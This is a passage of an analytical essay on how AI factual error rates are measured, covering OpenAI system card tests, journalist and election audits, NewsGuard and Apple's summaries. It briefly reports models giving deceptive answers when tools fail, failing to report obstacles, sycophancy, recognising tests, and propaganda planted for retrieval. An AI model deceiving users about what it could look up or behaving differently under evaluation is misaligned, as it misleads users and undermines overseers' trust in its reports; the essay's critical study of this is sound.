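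Even after the improvement, more than one in nine answers from gpt-5-main had a major error. The rate users saw depended on the router. If it sent 80 percent of prompts to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, and both performed as they did in the test, about 10 percent of answers would have a major error. People who reached their usage limit got smaller models, which aren't in the table.

### Checking the grader

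To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which OpenAI took as a reason to trust the grader.

That's plausible, since looking up claims is tedious for people but not for a model. But OpenAI doesn't say who inspected the disagreements or how many they read. If the inspectors could see the grader's reasons and links, that may have swayed them toward its verdicts. It would have been better to have someone judge the disputed claims without knowing which verdict came from the grader.

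The 75 percent agreement is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates. The grader found errors in at most 12.9 percent of any model's claims. If the people checked a random sample of those claims, errors that only the grader saw could account for at most 12.9 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. The people must then have marked as wrong some claims that the grader passed, and these must make up at least 12 percent of the sample. That seems inconsistent with the grader finding more errors than people.

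The sample most likely contained extra claims that the grader had marked as wrong. That's a sensible way to study the grader's mistakes, but the 75 percent therefore doesn't show how reliable it is on ordinary claims. The people also didn't look for claims that the grader had failed to extract, and such omissions were common in Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews.

The exact rates are therefore uncertain, and correcting them would require knowing how often the grader errs in each direction. The comparison between models is more reliable, because a grader that misses a quarter of every model's errors still ranks the models correctly. The drop from 22.0 to 4.8 percent is probably too large for grading mistakes to explain, unless the grader was much more likely to miss errors written in GPT-5's style.

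### Long answers: LongFact and FActScore

OpenAI also used prompts from two public benchmarks that require long answers. LongFact contains questions, written by a language model, that call for details about a specific thing, such as a person or place, or about a broad concept. FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people. Accurate biographies of the same person can include different facts, so the grader has to check whatever the response includes.

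OpenAI used o3 as the grader for these tests. It first listed every claim in the answer that was relevant to the question. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer to "Who is Barack Obama?" contains six claims, including that he is an attorney. Then o3 took the claims in batches of ten, ran up to three web searches for each claim, and marked it true, false or unsure.

OpenAI published the grading instructions, so outsiders can run much the same test. If a model answered without web access, the grader should not count statements such as "no reliable information is available on the web" as errors, even if they are false. This is fair because the model couldn't search the web, but a user who believed the statement would still be misinformed.

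gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on these prompts, with browsing on or off. Since o3 was grading its own answers as well as its successor's, any favouritism would probably have made the gap look smaller than it was.

### Short answers: SimpleQA

GPT-5 looks much less impressive on SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI selected because older models got them wrong. The models answered without web access. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the third is the remainder.

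| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On these questions, gpt-5-thinking was wrong 40 percent of the time, but only 4.5 percent of its claims in reply to typical ChatGPT prompts were wrong. The second rate is lower partly because people mostly ask ChatGPT about less obscure things, and because it can look them up.

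The improvement over o3 varies just as much between tests. gpt-5-thinking made 13 percent fewer errors than o3 on SimpleQA, 65 percent fewer on ChatGPT prompts, and over 80 percent fewer on LongFact and FActScore. The gap on the long answers was about as large with browsing off, so browsing can't fully explain the difference. The improvement may be larger on long answers because the model has more choice over which facts to include. It can leave a birthplace out of a biography if it is likely to get it wrong, but a SimpleQA question might ask only for the birthplace. The two models' scores of 55 and 54 percent suggest that they have about the same factual knowledge, but gpt-5-thinking seems to be better at leaving out facts it would get wrong.

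The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini got less than half as many answers right as gpt-5-thinking, but it also got fewer wrong, because it declined to answer half the questions. A company's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether it ranked them by correct answers or by wrong ones. In a post that September, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that most evaluations encourage "guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty".

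OpenAI disabled the search tool or made it return error codes, then asked the models questions that required it. o3 gave deceptive answers 61 percent of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 11 percent of the time. The tool presumably worked in the main test, so that test's error rates leave out most failures of this kind.

### Offline tests and live tests

All the GPT-5 tests described so far are offline, meaning that the model answers a fixed set of prompts and no user depends on the answers. A live A/B test, like Google's live-traffic experiments, compares real users of the new model with a control group.

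OpenAI published results of both kinds for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. It had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o because of sycophancy in spring 2025. Sycophancy can spread misinformation because the model may confirm a user's false belief.

| Test | Result for gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Offline, on messages likely to provoke sycophancy | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or by 64% |
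| Live, free users | Sycophancy 69% less common |
| Live, paying users | Sycophancy 75% less common |

The two methods gave similar results, which is good evidence that the offline test reflected the model's real behavior. This was worth checking because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score on conversations like those in the offline test, and the model could have learned to do well on such conversations without changing much elsewhere.

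However, neither method shows how common sycophancy is. OpenAI picked the offline messages because they could elicit a bad response, and it published only relative changes for the live test. It published no live results for factual errors, though it could have graded the random sample of real responses from its sycophancy test for accuracy too.

A live test also captures changes in what people ask. The prompts in an offline test come from people using an older model, who might trust a better one with harder questions. But a live test exposes real users to the errors the company is counting.

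### The later versions of the test

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with a system card titled *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. AIGazine reported the new error rates, which OpenAI again measured using a grader with web access and prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The first row below is from the original GPT-5 card.

| Model and date of card | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
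|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the August and December cards, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while its rate of bad answers rose by half. The prompts, the grader or the model's settings must have changed. For example, a grader that splits answers into more claims, most of them trivially true, would lower the rate of wrong claims without lowering the rate of bad answers. Comparing the August figure of 4.5 percent with the December figure of 0.8 percent would therefore greatly overstate the progress. Within the December test, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better than GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 did worse than both.

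Claimer's *Public evidence library* records only relative improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the model made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

By September 2026, the flagged conversations had become the main test, and they are the only one covered in the hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI removes identifying details from the conversations, has the new model answer, and measures how often the answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI says that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. It warns that it expects the error rates to be much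 higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that tend to produce errors.

This test is useful for checking whether a known problem is fixed, but it is a poor substitute for the 2025 test. It no longer estimates how often typical users get a wrong answer. Like Google's thumbs-down reports, it also leaves out errors that users didn't notice. And it may exaggerate progress, because it uses conversations chosen because earlier models failed on them. This puts those models at a disadvantage, much as GPT-4 was on SimpleQA.

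OpenAI's October system cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also list only one hallucination test, which uses flagged conversations.

### A rate that changed in an afternoon

The launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a hallucination rate, but OpenAI changed it and then changed it back. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. On the afternoon of September 3, the page listed rates of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. it listed 2 and 9.4 percent, and by the next evening it listed 4.2 and 12.2 percent again.

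OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That's a fair explanation, but a few percentage points is a lot when the error rate is 4.2 percent. Astra made about a third as many errors as its predecessor on one set of figures and about a fifth as many on the other. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's system card gave hardly any details of the hallucination test and omitted even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much of the difference could be chance.

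### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. The November launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has no section on factuality, although the September post for two cheaper models, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, did.

*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports two relevant results from the new system card. When the search tool failed, the rate of made-up answers through OpenAI's API rose between versions from 7.58 percent to 23 percent. When a problem such as a missing file obstructed a task, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to report it 22.28 percent of the time, up from 11.09 percent. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but increases this large are a bad sign for anyone who relies on the model to report what it couldn't look up.

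极客公园 also reports results from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for its predecessor and 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's own, because Artificial Analysis takes only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and computes the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Calculated this way, gpt-5-thinking's 40 percent on SimpleQA would become 89 percent, because it declined so rarely. The rate is a good measure of how readily a model guesses, but it is little help in estimating how often a person using ChatGPT with web search will read something false.

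The timing of the tests is another difficulty. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI made substantial changes in the last three or four days before the launch, and that an OpenAI employee thought some early reviewers had missed them. An error rate measured the week before may therefore describe a slightly different model. According to 极客公园, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and the developer interface, but not in the ordinary ChatGPT chat, so a sample of ordinary chats would be the wrong set of prompts for estimating the model's error rate.

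Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model checks its facts more carefully when it detects a test, an offline test will underestimate its error rate in normal use. Prompts from real conversations should reduce this problem because they resemble the model's usual input, and a live test would avoid most of it.

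### Google and Anthropic

Google publishes benchmarks for factual accuracy, including its FACTS series. FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and a request, and tells it to answer using only the document. Models from three companies judge the answers, to limit the effect of any judge favoring its own company's models. An answer that barely addresses the request fails, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. Google later added FACTS tests of how accurately models answer from memory, how well they use search, and how accurately they answer questions about images.

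FACTS Grounding tests whether a model sticks to a supplied document, as office software must when it summarises a report, so it is closer to office use than SimpleQA is. But it measures unsupported claims rather than false ones, and models' FACTS scores can't replace the missing error rate for AI Overviews.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested for a different kind of fabrication. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of its system cards, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set calls for tools Claude doesn't have, such as a database, and the other refers to missing attachments. Both situations could easily arise in an office. For example, someone might forget to attach a report and receive a made-up summary of it.

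The same card includes MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts what it otherwise says is true when put under pressure. Claude Mythos Preview stayed honest 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6. MASK doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that has learned a false date can repeat it consistently without lowering its score.

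## Tests by journalists and election specialists

Oumi, OpenAI and Xu and colleagues used AI models for most of their grading, because people are too slow to check tens of thousands of claims. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and election officials have run tests in which people who know the subject read the answers.

### What expert graders add, and what they cost

The largest test by journalists of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Some of the errors it describes would be hard for an outsider to spot. In Czech Radio's test, Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, both cited a Czech website that the army's secret service had designated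 as a source of Russian disinformation. A grader who only compared an answer with the cited page would find nothing wrong with a claim copied from that site.

Journalists also notice what an answer leaves out. The Belgian broadcaster VRT received an answer from ChatGPT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but the answer omitted that scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the events. Climate change therefore intensified 86 percent of the events studied, whereas a reader of ChatGPT's answer would calculate 11 percent.

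This kind of checking is slow. Journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours, and the EBU and its partners needed 271 journalists to check about 3,000 answers. Even at an average of one hour per answer, that would be about 19 months of full-time work for one person. The EBU acknowledges that the method can't yet be repeated often enough to serve as a regular benchmark. But 19 months of one person's salary is a small expense for a company about to release a feature to a billion people.

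### The EBU and BBC study

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and some added questions about local news. The organisers based the shared questions on what audiences search for and didn't pick them for difficulty. Examples include "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

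Journalists then graded the answers without being told which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources back the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialising, meaning whether the assistant adds opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get enough information to understand the answer

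For each criterion, the journalist chose among no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind.

The first two rows of this table are the EBU's percentages. The accuracy row comes from the counts in its appendix and leaves out misquotations.

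| Answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

Gemini's overall result was twice as bad as the other assistants', almost entirely because of its sourcing. It made the fewest serious factual errors, though the most minor ones, and misquoted people more often. With misquotations included, all four assistants had error rates between 18 and 22 percent, with an average of 20.

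The wording of the broadcasters' prompts may have contributed to that. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Gemini often replied with phrases like "according to NPR" and then linked to a different source or to none. Journalists found such claims in 54 percent of its answers, and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that Gemini was echoing the request without actually following it. Most people don't name a broadcaster when they ask about the news, so they would probably see fewer false attributions. But 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, which makes them harder to check.

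The figure closest to a rate of false answers is therefore the 20 percent for accuracy, not the 45 percent. Many of those errors were outdated facts. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. If the organisers had chosen 30 questions like the second, the assistants would have seemed fairly reliable.

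The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26 percent at one to 67 percent at another. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers, so chance alone would rarely move a result more than about nine points from the average. Assistants may be worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may be stricter, and the study can't separate the two. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, but the EBU describes no similar check of answers that a journalist had passed. The process would have removed some false alarms without finding many missed errors.

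The broadcasters aren't neutral either, since they compete with AI assistants for readers and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI. One of the five criteria mainly protects the broadcasters' reputations. They also didn't grade any of their own articles this way, so nobody knows how many significant issues a typical news story would have. On the other hand, many of them normally block AI assistants from their websites, and they made the test easier by lifting those blocks while collecting the answers.

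### Change between the rounds

The BBC had published a first round in February 2025, using answers from December 2024. Among the answers the BBC itself graded, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between rounds, too large a drop to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could easily be chance, since the BBC graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Gemini's share of answers with accuracy problems fell from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy.

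Two changes in method complicate the comparison, probably in opposite directions. The first round mostly used paid versions, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Perplexity Pro. The second used the free versions with their default settings, because that is what most people have. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions earlier, so the second round had fewer developing stories, which are hard for assistants.

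By the time the EBU published the results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there seems to have been no later round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which by then described products more than a year old.

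In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried to deal with this by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from day to day, which the EBU's broadcasters couldn't have detected because they put each question to each assistant only once.

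### Elections before 2026

Elections are well suited to this kind of testing because the rules are public and vary from place to place, and a voter who gets the wrong date may miss the chance to vote.

In 2023 two European research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about the Swiss federal election and state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. Bing Chat based its answers on search results, so this was early evidence that using search results alone didn't make answers about elections reliable. European regulators later followed up on the findings.

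In the next large test, AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), about 50 researchers, journalists, American election officials and others rated answers from five models in January 2024. The testers included Francisco Aguilar, the official in charge of Nevada's elections. Proof News reported that a majority of testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message. PBS reported that four of the five models wrongly answered that Nevada voters couldn't register in the last weeks before an election, though the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019.

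The organisers queried the models through developer interfaces, which they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. An app that looks up the Nevada rules on the web might have got them right, so the 50 percent figure is better evidence about the models than about what voters saw.

### The 2026 midterms

The biggest election test so far covers the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives interim results from October 26. Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to collect 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

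In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could make someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across questions of all kinds, including ones about candidates and their policies, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

Error rates differed widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every product answered the same number of questions, the overall average implies a rate of about 7 percent for the other four. Gardner reports that a voter's choice of chatbot mattered more than the choice of question.

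In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, Dewey Digital also asked four of the questions in Spanish. It got a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't mislead voters, but it leaves them without an answer about when to vote, and a company that looked only at its error rate could miss this problem. When the Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15 percent of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

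Dewey Digital took its questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so Google's usual objection to outside tests, that nobody really searches for such things, would be weak here. The study has more serious weaknesses. The 13.9 percent comes from a sample of unstated size rather than all 151,872 answers, and Gardner doesn't explain who or what graded it. The study also asked about attacks on Democratic candidates but not on Republican ones, which could affect the results for candidates but would hardly affect those for voting rules.

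Two other studies from 2026 provide a check. *AI and Elections*, by the States United Democracy Center, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* in September 2026.

| Test | What it covered | Wrong or outdated | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
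| States United Democracy Center, late 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 8.2% and 6.9% | |
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 0% for both | Answers often incomplete |
| ISD, September 2026 | Generic questions in English | 12% | 16% incomplete or unclear |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Seven products, voting questions | 13.9% | |

ISD and Gardner agree closely on how many answers were wrong or outdated. Their figures for answers that could mislead a voter are 12 percent and 5.9 percent, respectively, but they define such answers differently. ISD counts every wrong or outdated answer as potentially misleading, while Gardner counts only those that could lead to a particular mistake. Both would count two of ISD's examples, in which Muse Spark, an AI model from Meta, put Election Day on November 4, a day late.

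States United found no verifiable errors in ChatGPT's answers in early 2026, yet in October about one in ten was wrong or outdated. States United may have asked easier questions or used a narrower definition of an error. Its test also came months earlier, before some deadlines had passed and some rules had changed, so answers that were right in February could be outdated by October. The choice of products also affects the comparison, because the worst results in Gardner's study came from Claude and Copilot, which States United didn't test.

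The States United Democracy Center also found that answers sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, according to its press release. This is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because there are only 50 states and their election websites rarely change address.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, uses a different method. It starts with claims that its staff have already shown to be false and checks whether chatbots repeat them. It puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways. If the false claim were that the Northvale railway had banned bikes, the prompts might be:

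- neutral: "Has the Northvale railway banned bikes?"
- leading: "Why did the Northvale railway ban bikes?"
- malicious: "Write a news report about the Northvale railway's ban on bikes."

The third kind of prompt, the malicious one, imitates someone who wants help spreading the claim. A chatbot that complies hasn't misled the person asking, who knows what they are doing, but it may have helped them mislead others. Averaging the results for all three kinds of prompt therefore mixes two risks. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 5 percent of neutral prompts, 15 percent of leading ones and 70 percent of malicious ones. Its average rate is 30 percent, although an ordinary user who asks a neutral question would get a false answer only one time in 20.

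Results from these audits have varied widely. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes an early audit in which ten chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in a third of their answers. A later audit of pro-China claims found a rate of 24 percent in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that when NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten pro-China claims in August 2026, the chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time.

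Because these figures come from audits of only ten claims, replacing one claim can change the overall rate by up to ten percentage points. NewsGuard also picks claims that are already spreading, so the rate, like a red team's, is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary questions. Comparisons over time are unreliable because each audit uses new claims, which may be harder or easier than the previous ones.

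However, chatbots probably do decline to answer less often than they used to. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that they declined 31 percent of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they gained web search. NewsGuard saw this as a reason that false answers had become more common. A chatbot that tries to answer every question will get some wrong that it would previously have declined.

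### Chatbots compared with search results

NewsGuard's audits usually lack a comparison with what people would have found without AI, but a joint test with the US broadcaster NPR included one. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard provided 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each story was the basis for one neutral and one leading question. In mid-July, researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

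NPR checked whether each AI answer began by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It rated answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent, didn't challenge the story at all. The failure rate is therefore about 25 percent if muddled answers count as failures, and 7 percent if they don't.

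Meta AI gave one of the answers that are hard to classify when it was asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The source was a video impersonating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a warning is better than nothing, but not much of a defence if the reader has to scroll past the disinformation to reach it.

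The search engines did worse than the chatbots, failing 18 of 120 tests, or 15 percent, even though NPR graded them leniently. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine false articles and one accurate one would pass. But all 300 tests used the same 15 stories, so one or two unusual stories could account for much of the gap.

The AI summaries above search results were the weakest. They debunked most of the stories, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and were mostly not right. For Bing, at least, showing a summary was sometimes worse than showing none.

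Google said its products had performed well but disputed the method. It argued that the queries were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still offered useful context and links. DuckDuckGo, another of the search engines, made a similar criticism. Google is surely right that few people ask about any one of these stories, but people do use chatbots to check claims. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43 percent of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, named fact-checking as a purpose. Testing chatbots on known falsehoods is a fair way to assess that use, though not searches on unrelated topics.

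### Propaganda written for machines

Some researchers fear that governments now publish propaganda mainly for AI models to read. They most often cite the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified the network in 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in Crimea.

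Lawfare describes how NewsGuard tested ten models on false corruption stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence campaign. Several models repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. The stories mentioned particular luxury properties, such as the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus. Few other pages discuss corruption involving a Cypriot casino, so a search for it finds the propaganda. Google had the same problem with the rocks, except that here someone created the page on purpose.

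How much this affects ordinary answers is in dispute. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 percent of responses about global conflicts. The figure seems to count citations of state-aligned media, and a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it. An answer about the Kremlin's position, for example, may reasonably link to the Kremlin. But citations can still lead readers to propaganda when the answer is accurate. In one of NewsGuard's tests, a chatbot correctly denied that Trump had ordered the closure of a US base in Greece, yet cited three Pravda articles that claimed he had.

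In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, which suggests that AI answers are no more exposed to propaganda than ordinary search. The test showed no sign that propagandists had found a way to target AI in particular. Anthropic's Claude was a partial exception, because it cited such sites more often in answers that failed than in those that debunked the story. Bad sources may have caused these failures, or there may have been few good sources on those stories.

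The remedy depends on how the falsehoods get into the answers. Propaganda could enter a model's training data, or the search engine could retrieve it when someone asks a question. NPR's stories were at most about seven months old, so many of the models had probably finished most of their training before the stories appeared. Those failures therefore more likely came from retrieval, which is also easier to fix because a company can rank the sites lower or withhold an answer.

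Wack's research also points to a lack of good sources. He and his colleagues tested models on false stories that had received little credible coverage. According to Abu-Fadel, the models rejected 93 percent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, which would explain some of the gap. But if the fact-checks account for most of it, publishing one good article about a false story may do more than trying to block hundreds of sites that repeat it.

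### Using these questions before a release

Companies could run all of these tests before releasing a feature. The questions cost almost nothing to reuse. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the news study lists kinds of error to look for, including invented links, an over-confident tone and answers that change to suit the wording of the question. Graders would be the main expense, which a company could limit by having experts grade a few hundred answers and using those grades to test how far it can trust an AI grader with the rest.

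The news and election questions came largely from real searches, so they can give a rough idea of how often people would get a bad answer on those subjects. NewsGuard's false claims are good for finding weaknesses but can't show how common bad answers would be. A company should keep these two kinds of result apart and report each of the three wordings separately. It should also run the same questions through its existing search engine, as NPR did. If the AI answers fail more often than the links they would push down the page, that is a strong reason not to show them for such questions.

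For elections, local officials could write the answer key and put an expiry date on each answer. The company would then rerun the test whenever an answer expired, in every language the feature supports. If the feature failed in Spanish, for example, the company could show Spanish speakers a link to the state's election office until it fixed the problem.

Testers would have to keep some of the questions secret from the company. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, so it would do better on a repeat of the test even if it still handled other false stories just as badly. A secret set of questions about different stories would show whether the company had fixed the underlying weakness or only the reported queries.

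Even a good set of questions goes out of date, because many errors concern events after the test. An assistant released in March 2025 could have answered "Who is the Pope?" correctly in every test before release and still have given the wrong name in May.

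## Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries show AI text to people who haven't asked a question. When an iPhone has several alerts waiting, a small language model condenses them into a single line. The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools, which also summarises emails and text messages. Human graders tested the feature before release, and Apple published the scores. Within months, it was showing false headlines under the names of the BBC and The New York Times.

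### The 2024 evaluation

Apple described its testing in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a technical report from July 2024. The model is small enough to run on the phone, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On its own it had trouble meeting Apple's specifications for summaries, so Apple trained an adapter, a small add-on that specialises the model for one task, using summaries written by a larger Apple model. Filters removed most of these summaries, including ones that didn't follow from the original text, so Apple was already guarding against false summaries during training.

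Apple (2024) evaluated 750 summaries each of emails, messages and notifications. The inputs included single items and "stacked" ones, meaning several items together, and Apple chose them to resemble real use. The graders were full-time Apple employees with degrees in writing-related subjects. Each grader saw the specification, the original text and the summary, then rated the summary good, neutral or poor for readability, coverage of the main points, groundedness, style and harmfulness. A summary was good overall only if it was good on all five, and poor if it was poor on any.

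| Summaries of | Good | Neutral | Poor | Poor, three rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 71.3% | 21.5% | 7.2% | 4.5–12.8% |
| Messages | 63.0% | 21.1% | 15.9% | 18.3–35.3% |
| Notifications | 74.9% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 12.9–48.3% |

Apple concluded that its model did better overall than the other small models. The table supports this, although one rival model produced fewer poor email summaries. One in ten of Apple's notification summaries was still poor, with a margin of error of only about two percentage points for a sample of 750.

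A summary could also fail for clumsy grammar or for leaving out something important, so the 10 percent isn't a rate of false summaries. The share graders marked poor for groundedness could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. Some of the neutral summaries may also have contained smaller inaccuracies.

Outperforming other models was also a rather weak test, because the alternative to a summary is the original alert, which is already a summary, usually by a journalist who has read the story. TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable* (2025) argues that notification summaries save seconds at most, and that Apple had already reduced the clutter by grouping alerts. If that's all users gain, even a small share of false summaries is hard to justify.

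### Tests for harmful output

Apple also tested whether its summaries amplified sensitive content. In examples Apple wrote to provoke this, the summarising adapter avoided it over 99 percent of the time. That is a good result, but the test did not address false summaries that contain nothing sensitive, such as the later headline "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship".

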